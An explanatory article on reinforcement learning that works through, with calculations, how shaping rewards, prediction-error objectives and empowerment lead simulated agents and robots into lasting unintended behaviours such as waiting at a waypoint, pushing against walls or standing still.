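# Reward shaping and prediction-error objectives that produce unintended stable behaviours

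## What are shaping rewards and intrinsic rewards, and what makes a behaviour stable?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The designer chooses a reward that expresses what the agent should achieve, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 otherwise. Rewards like that often come too rarely for the agent to learn from, so designers add others. A shaping reward is any extra reward meant to guide or speed up learning. An intrinsic reward is a shaping reward that the agent computes from its own experience, such as from how badly it predicted what it would see next. Both can lead to lasting behaviour that nobody wanted, such as standing still, circling or watching noise.

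### An agent in a grid

For example, a robot might move around a five-by-five grid of cells. The cell it occupies is its state. It has five possible actions, which are to step up, down, left or right, or to wait. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. One corner cell is the goal. Stepping into the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run (an "episode"), while all other actions give 0. This is the task reward, which expresses what the designer wants done. Many papers call it the extrinsic reward.

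Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.9, the goal is worth 1 to a robot one step away, 0.9 from two steps away and 0.9³ = 0.729 from four. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the robot can expect to collect from that state onward, and a policy is optimal if no other policy gives any state a higher value. A reward c received on every step forever is worth c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), or 10c when γ = 0.9, so a small reward that repeats forever can be worth more than a larger one received once.

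At the start the robot does not know any of these values. Q-learning, a standard way of estimating them, keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, which brings a reward r and a new state s', the robot updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

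Here the maximum is over the actions a' available to the robot in s', and the learning rate α is a small number such as 0.1. Suppose every entry starts at zero. The first time the robot steps into the goal, the entry for that last step rises from 0 to 0.1, and no other entry changes. On the next run along the same route, the entry for the step before it rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Nonzero values spread back from the goal by about one cell each time the robot reaches the goal.

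The robot usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally takes a random one. If it keeps trying every action in every state, the table converges to the values of the optimal policy. Strictly, convergence also requires α to shrink over time, as Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, though they kept it fixed in their own experiments.

### Why designers add rewards

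Until the robot first reaches the goal, every update leaves the table essentially unchanged. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) measure how rare rewards are in a task. They represent the environment as a graph of possible moves and define reward density as the share of moves that give more reward than the baseline. A task has sparse rewards if that share is above zero but far below one. On their test map, 3 of 101 moves gave any reward, a density of about 0.03.

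Reward density is a poor guide to difficulty. Deleting up to four unrewarded moves from the map raised the density, yet random exploration over 200,000 steps reached the exit less often. The timing of the reward mattered more. In a cooperative game where agents block lasers so that others can pass, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a bonus for crossing a laser and then delayed it by zero to four steps. The sooner the bonus followed the crossing, the better the policy the agents learned. Adding rewards can therefore help because they can come right after the step that deserves them.

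Making the agent act more randomly is simpler than adding intrinsic rewards, but it is often not enough when rewards are sparse, according to Cho and Tran (2026) in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*. They also say that the usual remedy, combining intrinsic rewards with the task reward, makes credit assignment unstable, meaning that the learner struggles to work out which action earned which reward.

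In Q-learning, adding a shaping reward means replacing r in the update by r + F(s, s'), where F is the designer's bonus for moving from s to s'. An online textbook chapter, *Reward shaping*, works through a case on a four-by-three grid with a bonus based on distance to the goal. From one cell in the top row, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 0.12, a step away earns −0.24, and a bump into a wall earns −0.06. With α = 0.1 the entries become 0.012, −0.024 and −0.006 after a single try of each. The table now points towards the goal, and the agent has never been there. (That bonus has a special form, potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Most bonuses have no such guarantee.)

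For an intrinsic reward, the designer writes a formula rather than hints about the route, and the agent supplies the values as it acts. Usually, the agent receives both extrinsic (task) and intrinsic rewards and maximises their sum, as *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes. Sometimes there is no task reward, and the agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone.

*How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by Oudeyer and Kaplan, adopts the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's definition: a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it got, whatever those pieces mean. By this definition, a reward can come from inside the agent without being intrinsic. A reward for keeping a robot's battery full, for example, comes from inside the robot but isn't intrinsic, because it presupposes that a certain sensor measures energy. Barto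 and his co-authors doubt that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. They argue that all reward signals arise inside the agent and that the difference is one of degree.

### Three uses of prediction error

Many intrinsic rewards are based on prediction error, the difference between what the agent's model predicted and what the agent observed. Designers have used the size of this error, E, in three ways that produce quite different behaviour, and Oudeyer and Kaplan give a formula for each.

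An error-minimising reward is high where the error E is low, for example r = C/E, with C a constant. This has been called a motivation for familiarity, and it typically will not push an organism to explore. An error-seeking reward is high where the error is high, r = C × E, and is the usual form of artificial curiosity. A learning-progress reward depends only on how much the error falls, r = E − E', where E' is the error on the same situation after the model has learned from it.

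For an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot can look at a blank wall, a leaf in the wind, or a toy whose motion it can learn, and let C = 1.

| What the robot watches | Error before practice | Error after practice | Error-minimising reward per step, after practice | Error-seeking reward per step, after practice | Total learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
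| Leaf in the wind | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Learnable toy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The error-minimising robot ends up at the wall, and the error-seeking robot ends up at the leaf. Only the learning-progress robot has a reason to pick up the toy, and that reason is temporary. Successive falls in error on one object add up to the first error minus the last, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, however long the robot continues. The wall, by contrast, gives a reward of 10 on every step.

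Progress is easy to compute wrongly. If the designer compares recent error with slightly earlier error regardless of the situation, a robot that turns from the leaf to the wall scores 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, more than it could ever score by learning about the toy. Oudeyer and Kaplan use the same example of a leaf and a white wall to show that this comparison makes no sense. They propose comparing errors only within the same situation or a group of similar ones.

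"Prediction error reduction" can mean rewarding an agent either for low error or for falling error. *Reflexive Reinforcement Learning*, by Lyons and Herrmann, uses the phrase for a reward of 1 whenever the agent's position stays the same from one step to the next, which is an error-minimising reward. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, a survey of motivation in groups of robots, conflates the two meanings when it describes a robot that is to "maximize prediction progress, i.e., to minimize the prediction errors". But Barto and his co-authors, describing Jürgen Schmidhuber's early proposal for artificial curiosity, call it crucial that the agent earns reward for improving its predictions and not for making correct ones. The confusion may arise partly because all these agents contain a model that trains to lower its own error, although they differ in what the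 policy is rewarded for. The reward formula is therefore a safer guide than the label.

*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) notes that the literature often confuses novelty with prediction error, too. Novelty depends on whether the agent has met a pattern before, while prediction error depends on whether the agent expected it now. A familiar doorbell ringing at three in the morning is unexpected but not novel. The distinction between level and change also applies to novelty.

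### Three senses of "stable"

The word "stable" covers at least three reasons a behaviour can last. In the earlier five-by-five grid, suppose the designer marks a waypoint four steps from the goal and, as a hint about the route, gives the robot a reward of 0.09 for every step that ends there, forgetting that the robot can wait. Waiting at the waypoint forever is worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, while walking on to the goal is worth 0.729. Waiting a while and then leaving is worth something in between, so the robot stays.

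This behaviour is stable because it is *optimal* under the combined task and shaping reward. Better training will not remove it, and giving future rewards more weight makes it worse. With γ = 0.99, the waypoint is worth 9 and the goal 0.97. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that an arbitrary shaping term can make bad policies optimal. In the extreme case, F = −R, the shaping term cancels the task reward R exactly and every policy is as good as any other. Solving for the best policy can establish optimality in a small grid, but this is usually impossible in a large environment. There, finding a single policy with more combined reward disproves optimality, while failing to find one only makes optimality more likely.

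A behaviour can also last because learning has reached a *local optimum*, where every small change to the policy earns less reward, even though some other policy would earn more of the same reward. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) gives an example in which the reward is closeness to the goal. From its starting position, the agent learns to move to a spot short of the goal and gets stuck there. When the reward also favours distance from that spot, the agent quickly learns to reach the goal.

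Traps of this sort can occur without a shaping reward. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) reports tests on a seven-by-seven grid with one-way barriers shaped like upside-down cups, which an agent can enter from any side but leave only through the bottom. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.5. R-learning, a standard algorithm, found the optimal policy only when it explored enough, although versions that explored less improved faster at first. Evidence for a local optimum should show that a better policy exists under the same reward, and that more exploration or a different starting point finds it. For Q-learning with a table, the convergence result means that such a trap is temporary in principle, but escaping it may take more training than is practical.

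In the third sense, which comes from engineering, a behaviour is *self-restoring* if the agent and environment together return to it after a disturbance, as a pendulum returns to rest. To test this, we hold the policy fixed, move the robot somewhere else and see whether it returns. In the waypoint grid, if we push the robot one cell towards the goal, going back is worth 0.9 and carrying on is worth 0.81, so it goes back. If we push it two cells, the values swap and it walks to the goal. Waiting at the waypoint is thus optimal for a robot already there, but the robot returns to it only after a small push.

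Showing that a behaviour restores itself requires a set of such pushes, with a record of how far each one went and how often the robot came back. A high visit frequency, the share of time an agent spends in a cell, is not enough, since the agent may stay there only because nothing has moved it. The seven-by-seven grid study uses the term "limit-cycles" for suboptimal behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour restores itself, but the term alone is not evidence. The experiment varied how much the agent explored and did not push it out of a cycle.

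### "Unintended" depends on the designer

None of these tests shows whether a behaviour is a fault, because that depends on what the designer wanted. Lyons and Herrmann wanted their agent to favour walls and corners, since a lost robot with no task reward to follow can work out where it is more easily near fixed features. The same policy would be a failure for a designer who hoped the robot would explore the room. An unintended stable behaviour is a lasting behaviour that the trained reward supports and the designer did not want, and showing that the designer did not want it takes separate evidence.

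One way to supply it is to keep the designer's measure separate from the reward, as Barto and colleagues do. Their agent lives in a six-by-six grid with two boxes that can hold food, and its "fitness" is the amount of food it eats in its lifetime. It learns by Q-learning from a separate reward, which may depend on its hunger and on whether the boxes are open. The experimenters tried 54,000 such rewards and scored each by how much food the agent ate. The waypoint robot needs a separate score of this kind, such as the share of episodes that end at the goal, because its combined reward rises from 0.729 to 0.9 when it stops going to the goal.

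## Why does an agent rewarded for predictability settle at walls and corners?

An agent may settle at a wall because it is rewarded for staying in the same place, and only a wall can hold it there. This happens in Lyons and Herrmann's grid experiments, where the "prediction error reduction" reward does not measure prediction error. A reward that did measure it would favour corners in the same grid. Whether it would also favour plain walls depends on how the designer measures the error and what the agent can sense.

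### Four rewards in four arenas

Lyons and Herrmann asked what a robot should do while it has no task reward to follow, for example because it is lost. Their simulated agent tries to step up, down, left or right on every turn. It has no waiting action, so it stays in its cell only when it tries to walk into a wall or an obstacle. With probability ε = 0.75 it picks one of the four moves at random, and otherwise it takes the move it currently rates highest. Lyons and Herrmann chose this much randomness so that the agent would learn to plan ahead, since it often cannot correct an error on the next step. They used a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of α = 0.1, and trained each agent for 10⁷ episodes of 42 steps.

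Lyons and Herrmann used four arenas: (a) an empty room, (b) a winding corridor with a dead end, (c) a room with a large triangular obstacle, and (d) a small room joined to a large one. For each arena and each of four rewards, they mapped the values the agent had learned.

| Reward | Formula for one step | Where the learned values were high |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | H(x, a), minus 1 for a collision | Far from walls, and in the passage between the two rooms |
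| γ-empowerment | −1 if the position is unchanged, otherwise 0 | Almost all open space, right up to the walls, with no clear peak |
| Prediction error reduction | 1 if the position is unchanged, otherwise 0 | Beside walls and obstacles |
| Corner favouring | 1 if the new cell has more than one occupied neighbour, otherwise 0 | Corners, and the diagonal side of the triangle |

H(x, a) is the entropy of the agent's next position when it takes action a in cell x. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is certain has 0 bits, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. The triangle's diagonal side scores as a corner because a slanted line on a grid is a staircase, with a corner at every step.

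The prediction-error formula is the γ-empowerment formula with the opposite sign, so it rewards collisions instead of punishing them. It does not compare a forecast with an observation, and the agent trains no model that could make a forecast. Lyons and Herrmann use this reward as a proxy, assuming that prediction is easy where nothing changes, and leave rewards for correctly predicting the agent's state to future work.

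The paper also describes this reward in two ways. The formula and the text beside it describe a reward for an unchanged position, but the caption of the value map describes one for "obtaining sensory values of obstacles or walls", and the section on corners describes one for sensing anything in any direction. An agent rewarded for an unchanged position has to keep pushing against the wall, while one rewarded for sensing a wall can walk along it indefinitely and collect the same reward. Both rewards would give high values near walls, so the map alone does not show which one the agent received.

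Lyons and Herrmann wanted this attraction to walls because it could help lost robots. Corners provide more information about location and are out of the way of other moving things. Lyons and Herrmann imagine a cycle in which the robot explores surprising regions, returns to the edge to work out where it is, and then sets off again.

### What pushing against a wall is worth

The published formula is simple enough that we can work out by hand what the agent should learn. Lyons and Herrmann do not give the calculations that follow.

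An agent that always takes its best action can push against a wall forever and receive 1 on every step, for a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The 42-step limit hardly matters, because the first 42 rewards make up 9.88 of the 10. A corner has the same value for this agent, because the agent can push against only one wall at a time. If the agent starts d moves from the nearest wall cell, it must walk d steps before it receives any reward, so the value is 10 × 0.9^d, or 9 at one move and 8.1 at two.

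With exploration noise of ε = 0.75, the agent makes its preferred move with probability 0.25 + 0.75/4 = 0.4375 and each of the other three with probability 0.1875. If its preferred move is into a wall away from a corner, it therefore stays put 43.75% of the time. In a corner, one of the other three moves also runs into a wall, so it stays put 62.5% of the time.

Whether the learned values reflect this depends on the algorithm. An off-policy learner, such as Q-learning, estimates what the best actions would earn, even while the agent is acting partly at random. An on-policy learner estimates what the agent earns with its random moves included. Solving for both sets of values in an empty five-by-five room gives:

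| Cell | Off-policy value | On-policy value |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 10 | 4.41 |
| Wall cell next to a corner | 10 | 3.87 |
| Middle of a wall | 10 | 3.71 |
| One move in from the middle of a wall | 9 | 2.99 |
| Centre of the room | 8.1 | 2.69 |

The on-policy learner values corners most, but it would not walk along a wall to reach one. In the wall cell next to a corner, pushing against the wall is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.87 = 4.48, while stepping into the corner is worth 0.9 × 4.41 = 3.97, so the agent stays and pushes. An agent whose value map shows high values at corners can therefore still spend much of its time at plain walls. Lyons and Herrmann show value maps but not visit frequencies, so their results do not show how the agent divided its time.

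It is also unclear whether Lyons and Herrmann used an on-policy or off-policy learner. Their update formula takes the maximum over the next actions, as Q-learning does, but they describe the approach as on-policy. The γ-empowerment results suggest that random moves affected the maps. An agent in full control of its moves can always avoid collisions, even in a corner, so a pure off-policy learner would give every cell a value of exactly 0 under that reward. They instead saw regions of higher and lower value, although the high region was wider than they expected. The learner may have been on-policy, or the maps may average over actions.

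Staying at walls maximises the reward under either method. The behaviour is also self-restoring, because wherever we move the agent in the five-by-five room, its best move takes it back towards a wall, though possibly a different one.

Even a small collision bonus added to a task reward could keep the agent from its goal, as the waypoint bonus did in the earlier grid. Lyons and Herrmann avoid this by keeping two separate policies and using the intrinsic one only while there is no task reward. They warn that in reinforcement learning, a small reward the agent collects often can dominate a better one it rarely finds.

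### Is a wall really more predictable?

Now suppose the agent is rewarded for real predictability instead of the proxy. A predictor is given the grid, the agent's cell and the move the agent prefers, but not the move the random choice will produce. The uncertainty about the agent's next position then depends on the walls around the agent. Lyons and Herrmann do not make this comparison either.

In the open, the four moves lead to four different cells, with probabilities 0.4375, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.1875. The entropy is

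−0.4375 log₂ 0.4375 − 3 × 0.1875 log₂ 0.1875 ≈ 1.88 bits.

At a plain wall, one of the four outcomes is "stay here" instead of "one cell further on", but the probabilities are the same, so the entropy is again 1.88 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is. It stays with probability 0.625 and reaches each of two other cells with probability 0.1875, which gives 1.33 bits. At a dead end with walls on three sides, the entropy falls to 0.70 bits.

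| The agent pushes or steps | Collision reward per step, on average | Entropy of next position (bits) | Mean squared error of best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 0 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| Against a plain wall | 0.44 | 1.88 | 0.53 |
| Into a corner | 0.63 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| Into a dead end | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Corners and dead ends are more predictable, as measured by entropy, than a plain wall or open floor, which are equally predictable. The collision reward, a proxy for predictability, is 0.44 per step at the wall and zero in the open, so the attraction to plain walls comes from the proxy.

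The last column of the table complicates this, because entropy treats all wrong cells as equally wrong, while squared error depends on how far the agent lands from the forecast. A wall stops the agent from moving in one direction, so its possible landing places lie closer together. Under squared error, a plain wall is therefore easier to predict than open floor, and the collision reward ranks all four situations correctly. This matters because learned predictors often train on squared error. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, for instance, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) reward predictable behaviour and estimate the entropy of each step from the logarithm of a neural network's squared error.

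All these differences come from the agent's random choices. If the predictor receives the agent's actual move as input, it can predict the next cell with certainty in a known grid where moves never slip. The entropy is then 0 in the open, at a wall and in a corner, so an error-minimising reward is the same in every cell and every policy is equally good. While the model is still learning, the agent could briefly stay near familiar cells because the model has had more practice predicting them, but that preference would disappear once the model had learned the whole grid.

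Jarne Ornia and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. They define two entropies for a state x, where P(x, u, y) is the probability that action u leads to state y:

- *Local entropy* measures uncertainty about the next state before the action is known. It includes randomness in the agent's choice.
- *Surrogate entropy*, s(x, u) = −Σ P(x, u, y) log P(x, u, y), measures the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

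On average, the surrogate is never larger than the local entropy, and the two are equal if the policy always picks the same action in a given state. In a deterministic environment, the surrogate is zero for every policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues train on the surrogate partly because it leads the agent to less uncertain parts of the environment without directly discouraging exploration.

Their agents avoided randomness in the environment itself, so a wall would attract them only if standing beside it made the environment less random. In one grid task, part of the floor was slippery, and an agent on it had a 35% chance of spinning to face a random direction. Agents trained with the predictability term consistently walked around this area, while agents trained on the task reward alone did not learn to avoid it. In another task, agents with the predictability term learned to switch off a moving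 obstacle before crossing the room, although using the switch reduced the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to 0.95.

The entropy that Lyons and Herrmann computed for their entropy reward probably included the agent's random choice of moves. They describe no randomness apart from the agent's exploration, so H(x, a) would be zero everywhere if it were the entropy once the move is known. The entropy reward would then be identical to the γ-empowerment reward, but the two rewards produced visibly different maps.

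### What changes when the agent can see only nearby objects

So far the predictor has forecast the agent's position. Most robots do not observe their position directly, and predict sensor readings instead. If the sensor has a short range, open floor can then be more predictable than walls.

An agent rewarded for the predictability of its sensor value would settle in the middle of the room if the sensor counted the occupied cells next to the agent, as it does in Lyons and Herrmann's corner reward. Far from any wall, the reading is 0 and stays 0 after any move, so its entropy is 0. At a wall away from the corners, the agent stays beside the wall with probability 0.8125 and steps away with probability 0.1875, which gives 0.70 bits. In a corner, the reading stays at 2 with probability 0.625 and drops to 1 otherwise, which gives 0.95 bits.

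A robot that needs to know where it is has the opposite problem, since it can't work out its position from blank sensor readings. Roy, Burgard and colleagues (1998) measured this in *Coastal Navigation* for Minerva, a tour-guide robot with laser range finders. For each cell on a map of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, they simulated likely sensor readings and calculated how much uncertainty about the robot's position would remain. The uncertainty was greatest in the centre of the large open hall and smallest near the walls. Their planner therefore routed Minerva along the walls, much as ships without satellite navigation stay near a coast.

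The benefit is largest for robots with poor sensors. Roy and Thrun, in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, compared such a planner with one that takes the shortest path, at different laser ranges. The coastal planner left the robot less uncertain about its position at the goal at every range, and the advantage was much greater at short ranges. A robot with no range sensor can use touch. *A Scalable Method for Solving High-Dimensional Continuous POMDPs Using Local Approximation* (2012) describes a simulated robot that can sense its position only by touching walls. The best route to a target on the bottom wall first approached a side wall.

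These results support Lyons and Herrmann's idea that a lost robot should look for a wall, but not that it should be rewarded for staying there. Roy and Thrun give a reward only at the goal, and make it larger when the robot arrives more certain of its position. Their robot visits an obstacle, works out its own position and moves on. They also give collisions an infinite penalty, whereas the "prediction error reduction" reward encourages them. The agent in the grid experiments is never lost, because its learned values are attached to its true cell, so bumping into a wall gives it no new information about its position. The experiments show that the reward makes walls valuable, but they don't test whether this would help a lost robot find its way.

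### Empowerment pulls towards open space

Two of the four rewards made the agent value open space, and Lyons and Herrmann designed them to imitate a quantity called empowerment. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

𝔈 = max I(S; A), where I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A).

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is what it senses afterwards, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing A. H(S) is large when the agent can bring about many different outcomes. H(S|A) is the uncertainty about S that remains once A is known, which an agent rewarded for predictability also tries to reduce. Empowerment therefore also rewards predictable consequences, but only if the agent can choose among a variety of them. An agent in a corner has few options, so its empowerment is low even though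 the consequences of its actions are predictable.

In a deterministic grid, H(S|A) is zero, and empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. Suppose an agent can step in four directions or wait, and looks five steps ahead in a large empty room. It can reach 61 cells from the middle (5.93 bits of empowerment), 36 from a plain wall (5.17 bits) and 21 from a corner (4.39 bits). An agent rewarded for predictability has no reason to prefer any position in this grid, while one rewarded for empowerment does better on the open floor than at a wall, and better at a wall than in a corner.

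The published maps show the same pattern. In a ten-by-ten maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) found high empowerment in the centre of a grid and low empowerment in its corners, where the agent has few choices. A waiting passenger also raised the empowerment of nearby cells, because the agent could do something there that it couldn't before.

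Exact empowerment takes a lot of computation because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Lyons and Herrmann therefore sum a one-step measure over time, discounted by γ, and call the result γ-empowerment. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, also sum one-step empowerment, and report that the sum is still high in states from which the agent can reach many others. But the collision penalty that Lyons and Herrmann actually use is a cruder measure. It gives the same score to a cell with 61 reachable cells around it as to one with 40, provided the agent can avoid bumping into anything. This may be why their map showed a broad plateau. They compare it to ordinary empowerment with a much longer horizon, which can also flatten a map. Salge and colleagues point out that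 an agent looking 100 steps ahead in a small maze could reach every cell from every other, so all cells would score the same.

Ji, Levine and colleagues proved only recently, in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), that empowerment favours central places. They consider all the distributions of future states that an agent can bring about from a given starting state, and show that the starting state's empowerment is the radius of this set. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A state with high empowerment is central in the sense that an agent can reach very different futures from it. In an empty five-by-five grid, the middle cell has the highest empowerment, and an agent trained to seek empowerment walks there.

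However, the most central state is not always in the middle of the floor. When Ji and colleagues divided a grid with a wall that had a narrow door and gave the agent a long horizon (γ = 0.95), empowerment was highest at the door, from which the agent can quickly reach either side. With γ = 0.5, the centres of the two sides scored high as well. Similarly, in Lyons and Herrmann's two-room arena, the entropy reward gave the passage a higher value than other confined spaces. In another of Ji and colleagues' grids, the agent picked up a key that opened more of the map before going to the centre.

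Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle. Empowerment is highest near the box if the agent can push and see it, but the same in every cell if the agent can push it without seeing it. If the box is fixed, it blocks the agent's movement, so empowerment is lower around it.

Noise can even send an empowerment-seeking agent back to a corner. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid with a narrow corridor leading to an open square in which the permitted moves differ from cell to cell. A wrong move sends the agent to the top-left corner, from which it has only a small chance of escaping on each step. The study calculated empowerment for sequences of one to six moves that the agent must fix in advance. Because the agent cannot respond to the noise during a sequence, it has little control inside the square, and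 even less with longer sequences. Empowerment is higher in the safe corridor, so the agent prefers to stay there. Empowerment-seeking agents usually move towards open space, but this depends on their being able to control where they go within it.

An agent that seeks the most empowered state also settles in one place. In an empty room, it walks to the middle and has no reason to leave. Ji and colleagues distinguish this objective from a second one, which rewards the agent for using its options and sends it out in different directions. If the designer wants the agent to complete a task, an agent that stops in the centre or in a doorway may be as much of a failure as one that stops against a wall. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal unless the goal is a highly empowered state.

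## Do robots and simulated agents also settle into predictable states?

Robots and simulated agents trained for predictability often settle into predictable states if they keep observing what they expect while idle, and the outcome depends mostly on this condition. Such agents have stopped moving, circled on the spot and ended their own episodes early. Similar objectives have also produced wall following, good Tetris play and balancing.

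### A robot that trains itself to be predictable

Der and Liebscher, in *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, wanted a robot to develop behaviour without being given a task. Their robot has a controller, which turns the sensor readings x(t) into a motor command, and a model, which forecasts the next readings. Both learn from the squared prediction error:

E = ‖x(t+1) − x_predicted(t+1)‖²

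The model adjusts its parameters m to reduce this error, and the controller adjusts its own parameters c to reduce the same error:

Δm = −η ∂E/∂m and Δc = −ε ∂E/∂c

Here η and ε are learning rates. The first rule is ordinary model learning. The second changes the robot's behaviour so that its readings become easier to predict. This pushes the robot in the same direction as an error-minimising reward would, although the robot does not plan ahead or add up rewards.

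A robot that stands still in a room where nothing moves gets the same sensor readings at every step. A model can predict those perfectly, so the prediction error E is zero, and no other behaviour can lower it. Der and Liebscher call doing nothing a "trivial solution" and say that the robot needs some drive to act.

In their first experiments, they fixed the robot's forward speed so it could not stop, and let the controller choose only how fast to turn. They also replaced the learned model with the simplest possible forecast, that the sensor readings will not change. The prediction error is then the sum of the squared changes in the readings. This resembles Lyons and Herrmann's reward for an unchanged position, but with sensor readings instead of position. The robot can still keep its readings steady by driving parallel to a wall or keeping a ball in front of its sensors.

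The controller was a single artificial neuron, y = tanh(Σ cᵢxᵢ), where xᵢ is the reading of infrared sensor i and y is the turning speed. To find out which way to change the weights cᵢ, the robot added a small oscillation h(t) to the neuron's input and applied the rule Δcᵢ = −ε xᵢ h(t) E, where E is the error. If the error is larger when the oscillation pushes one way, the weights shift the other way. A weight doesn't change while its sensor reads zero, so the robot learns mainly when it is near something.

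Der and Liebscher ran this on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot, which learned several behaviours within a few minutes, each determined by the surroundings and the trainer. When the trainer held a table tennis ball in front of the robot for a while, it learned to keep the ball there, and the weights settled after about 40 steps. It learned this even with a damaged front sensor. When the trainer repeatedly started it at a suitable angle to a wall, it learned to follow the wall.

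In one run the robot followed the inner wall of a circle for about 200 steps of 2 cm each, until the experimenters moved it to the outer wall of a smaller circle. It adapted quickly and held its new course for about 400 steps. A disturbance then shifted it to a course closer to the wall, which Der and Liebscher describe as "completely stable". The 400-step course was evidently not stable against every disturbance. The closer one may have been, but this run can't confirm it, because Der and Liebscher report no further disturbances and the robot was still learning.

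### Making rest unstable

Der and Liebscher wanted the drive to act to emerge from learning as well, so they reversed time in the prediction. The model takes the new readings x(t+1) and reconstructs the previous ones, x̂(t). The time-loop error is the squared distance between the real and reconstructed readings, F = ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖².

Their simplest example has one reading x, which can stand for the robot's speed. The controller multiplies the speed by c, and a random disturbance ξ is added:

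x(t+1) = c x(t) + ξ

A forward model predicts c x(t), so its squared error is ξ² whatever the value of c. The backward model divides by c instead:

x̂(t) = x(t+1)/c = x(t) + ξ/c, so F = ξ²/c²

A larger c therefore gives a smaller error. With ξ = 0.1, F is 0.04 at c = 0.5 and 0.0025 at c = 2. Gradient descent on F gives the learning rule Δc = εξ²/c³, with the constant factor absorbed into ε, so a positive c can only grow. While c is below 1, the speed shrinks at every step and the robot comes to rest. Once c passes 1, the speed grows at every step, so even the slightest disturbance sets the robot moving in a random direction.

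A real robot's speed is limited, so the working controller sets the target speed to y = tanh(cx + H), where H is a bias that the robot also learns. With c = 1.5 and H = 0, the robot has two steady speeds, about 86% of its maximum forwards and backwards. The learning rule pushes H against the current direction of travel until the robot reverses, so it moves back and forth irregularly.

The same rule gets the robot away from obstacles. The size of each update depends on the squared difference between the target speed and the speed measured at the wheels. A collision makes this difference much larger, so H changes quickly and the robot reverses almost at once. Der and Liebscher report that the robot survived in "nearly arbitrary environments" without getting stuck in corners or on other obstacles. They saw the same reversals on a larger robot, the Pioneer, but do not report how many collisions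 they observed with either robot.

This approach, which Smith Bize (2015) calls homeokinesis in *Self-Organisation of Internal Models in Autonomous Robots*, seeks predictable situations while staying sensitive. Homeostasis, by contrast, keeps internal variables such as body temperature steady. Der, Hesse and Martius, in *Self-organization of sensorimotor coordination*, applied homeokinesis to simulated snakes, rolling spheres and wheeled vehicles. The vehicles did not get stuck, even in long runs in an overcrowded arena. A Khepera robot at first seemed to avoid a movable box, then pushed it around as its predictions improved, though it still turned away from fixed walls.

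A later version, in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013), replaces the time-loop error with an information measure and avoids the matrix inversions that homeokinesis requires. In an example with two stable states, the controller's bias settles at an equilibrium when the robot estimates the measure over a very long time window, but keeps oscillating when the window is short.

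### SMiRL: environments that keep disrupting the agent

Homeokinesis gets rid of the resting state by changing the objective. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, instead rewarded familiarity and chose environments where resting is hard. SMiRL stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". During each episode the agent fits a probability distribution p to the states it has seen so far, and its reward for reaching a state s is

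r = log p(s)

This objective rewards familiar states rather than accurate forecasts, and the method needs no model of what an action will do. In Tetris, p gives the probability that each square of the board is filled. A square that has been full 90% of the time contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward when it is full and ln 0.1 = −2.30 when it is empty. The policy also receives the parameters of p, so the agent can learn to accept surprising states now to reach more familiar ones later.

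Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events keep happening even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In Tetris, new pieces keep arriving, and in two scenarios from the video game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. A simulated humanoid slides towards a cliff, rides a treadmill that carries it backwards, or stands on a pedestal while random forces and flying boxes hit it.

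After 3,000 rounds of training on a small four-by-ten Tetris board, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs in Doom, and the humanoid fell less often in all three settings. Two novelty-seeking methods got worse at Tetris and Doom as they trained, and made the humanoid jump off the cliff and the pedestal.

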